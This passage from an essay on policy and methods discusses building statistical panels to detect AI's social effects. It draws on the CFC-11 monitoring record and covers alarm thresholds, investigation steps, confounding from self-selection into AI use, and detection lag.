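Stricter rules delay the detection of real effects. If AI moves two measures by three standard deviations each, each has an even chance of crossing its threshold in a given month. An alarm based on one measure would then take two months on average, and one that requires both to cross together would take four. An effect of one standard deviation would set off the single-measure alarm only about once in 44 months, and the paired alarm almost never. Averaging 12 months of readings reduces scatter by a factor of about 3.5 (√12),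 which would make an effect of that size detectable within a year or two. The gain is smaller if errors persist from month to month.

### From an alarm to an investigation

Each alarm needs a set response. An analyst would first check for ordinary explanations, such as a new form or a missing batch of data. The second operator would then look for the same change in its own panel. If the change appeared there too, the analysts would compare high-use and low-use places and check the change against the dates of AI events. Only anomalies that passed these checks would go to investigators, who would interview employers or teachers, read stored texts, and ask AI companies for specific usage figures.

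CFC-11 and HFC-23 show why the last step matters. Campaigners and reporters found the foam makers within weeks of the first CFC-11 paper. The HFC-23 gap has remained unresolved for years, and no one has tested the suspected factories from close by. Whittlestone and Clark expected the most natural failure to be a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions, so they advised starting with small projects that a particular department had requested. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in hospitals works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

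Investigators would also need legal powers. The UK's statistics office can already require businesses to answer surveys, under a 2017 law that Stein and colleagues suggest as a model. The four AI companies have agreed to collaborate with the new institute, but that may not be enough if an investigator asks for figures that could damage one of them. Operators should publish confirmed anomalies by a fixed deadline, even if they cannot yet explain them, so that nobody can withhold an awkward result by continuing to study it.

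### Where the comparison with air breaks down

AI's social effects are harder to monitor than long-lived gases, which mix evenly through the atmosphere and remain chemically identifiable. Hiring in Leeds is a poor guide to hiring in Lagos, a graduate's unemployment doesn't show whether AI caused it, and no equivalent of a mass balance relates the amount of AI use to the amount of harm.

Epidemiologists studying diet and tobacco face the same difficulty and get around it by sampling many people. AI use also leaves some traces, such as the excess style words in scientific abstracts. But sampling is expensive, because detecting a one-percentage-point change in something that half the population does, at three standard deviations, takes about 45,000 people in each survey round and in each place reported on separately. The traces are mostly in text, can change with each new model, and show only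 that someone used AI. Broad social monitoring will therefore be much coarser than the CFC-11 record and will miss small effects in small groups.

It is also becoming hard to find anyone whom AI has not affected. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, meaning direct use, from ambient exposure, which comes through other people and institutions. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked the patients. A similar problem arose in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which used other words as a comparison to estimate how often people would have said the words ChatGPT favours if it had never existed. ChatGPT may have changed how often people say the comparison words too. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours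 nor avoids and left out close synonyms.

Even if every place uses some AI, researchers can compare places that use different amounts of it, or compare current records with those from before 2022. Comparing places works only while their levels of use differ. If the effect is proportional to use, comparing a place at 60% with one at 20% reveals two-thirds of the effect in the first. Once they reach 80% and 70%, the comparison reveals only an eighth. Comparing places also fails for effects that spread between them. If AI-written applications make employers everywhere distrust cover letters, applicants in low-use towns suffer too, and the gap between places stays small. Comparing with records from before 2022 avoids this problem, but they become a less reliable baseline every year.

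A third difficulty is that people choose whether to use AI. Teenagers who are already becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look like the cause. Firms that adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway, and the dispute over remote work shows how hard it is to separate two changes that affected the same occupations. Bans, outages and staggered launches offer the best way around this problem because users do not choose them. These events are mostly brief, so they are suited to studying fast effects, such as a drop in coding output. Studying slow effects, such as a loss of skill or a change in how children learn to write, requires differences in access that last for years, and companies rarely delay a product in one country for that long. A government could create such differences deliberately by introducing AI to schools in a random order,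 though parents might object to their children getting it later or earlier than others.

The most serious policy objection to broad monitoring is that it may be too slow. Scientists took about five years to detect and publish the rise in CFC-11, and AI developers replace their models several times in that period. By the time a panel found a harm, the responsible model might have been replaced by a more capable one with different effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains in capability. It recommends that AI companies track how much of their research AI does, including the number and length of experiments that AI agents run and the share of code they write.

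Such indicators would warn of some dangers much sooner than any social statistic could. Many of the panel's series would also be faster than the CFC-11 record, since traffic data arrive daily and payroll data monthly. Quick tests and user complaints are most likely to miss effects that outlast a particular model, such as fewer entry-level jobs, so even a slow panel remains useful for detecting them. But a panel can't protect anyone from sudden or irreversible harm, which has to be prevented by other means. More frequent measurement also can't reveal an effect before it appears. If relying on AI in the first year of secondary school weakens pupils' writing three years later, those pupils will be close to leaving school when the test results show it.
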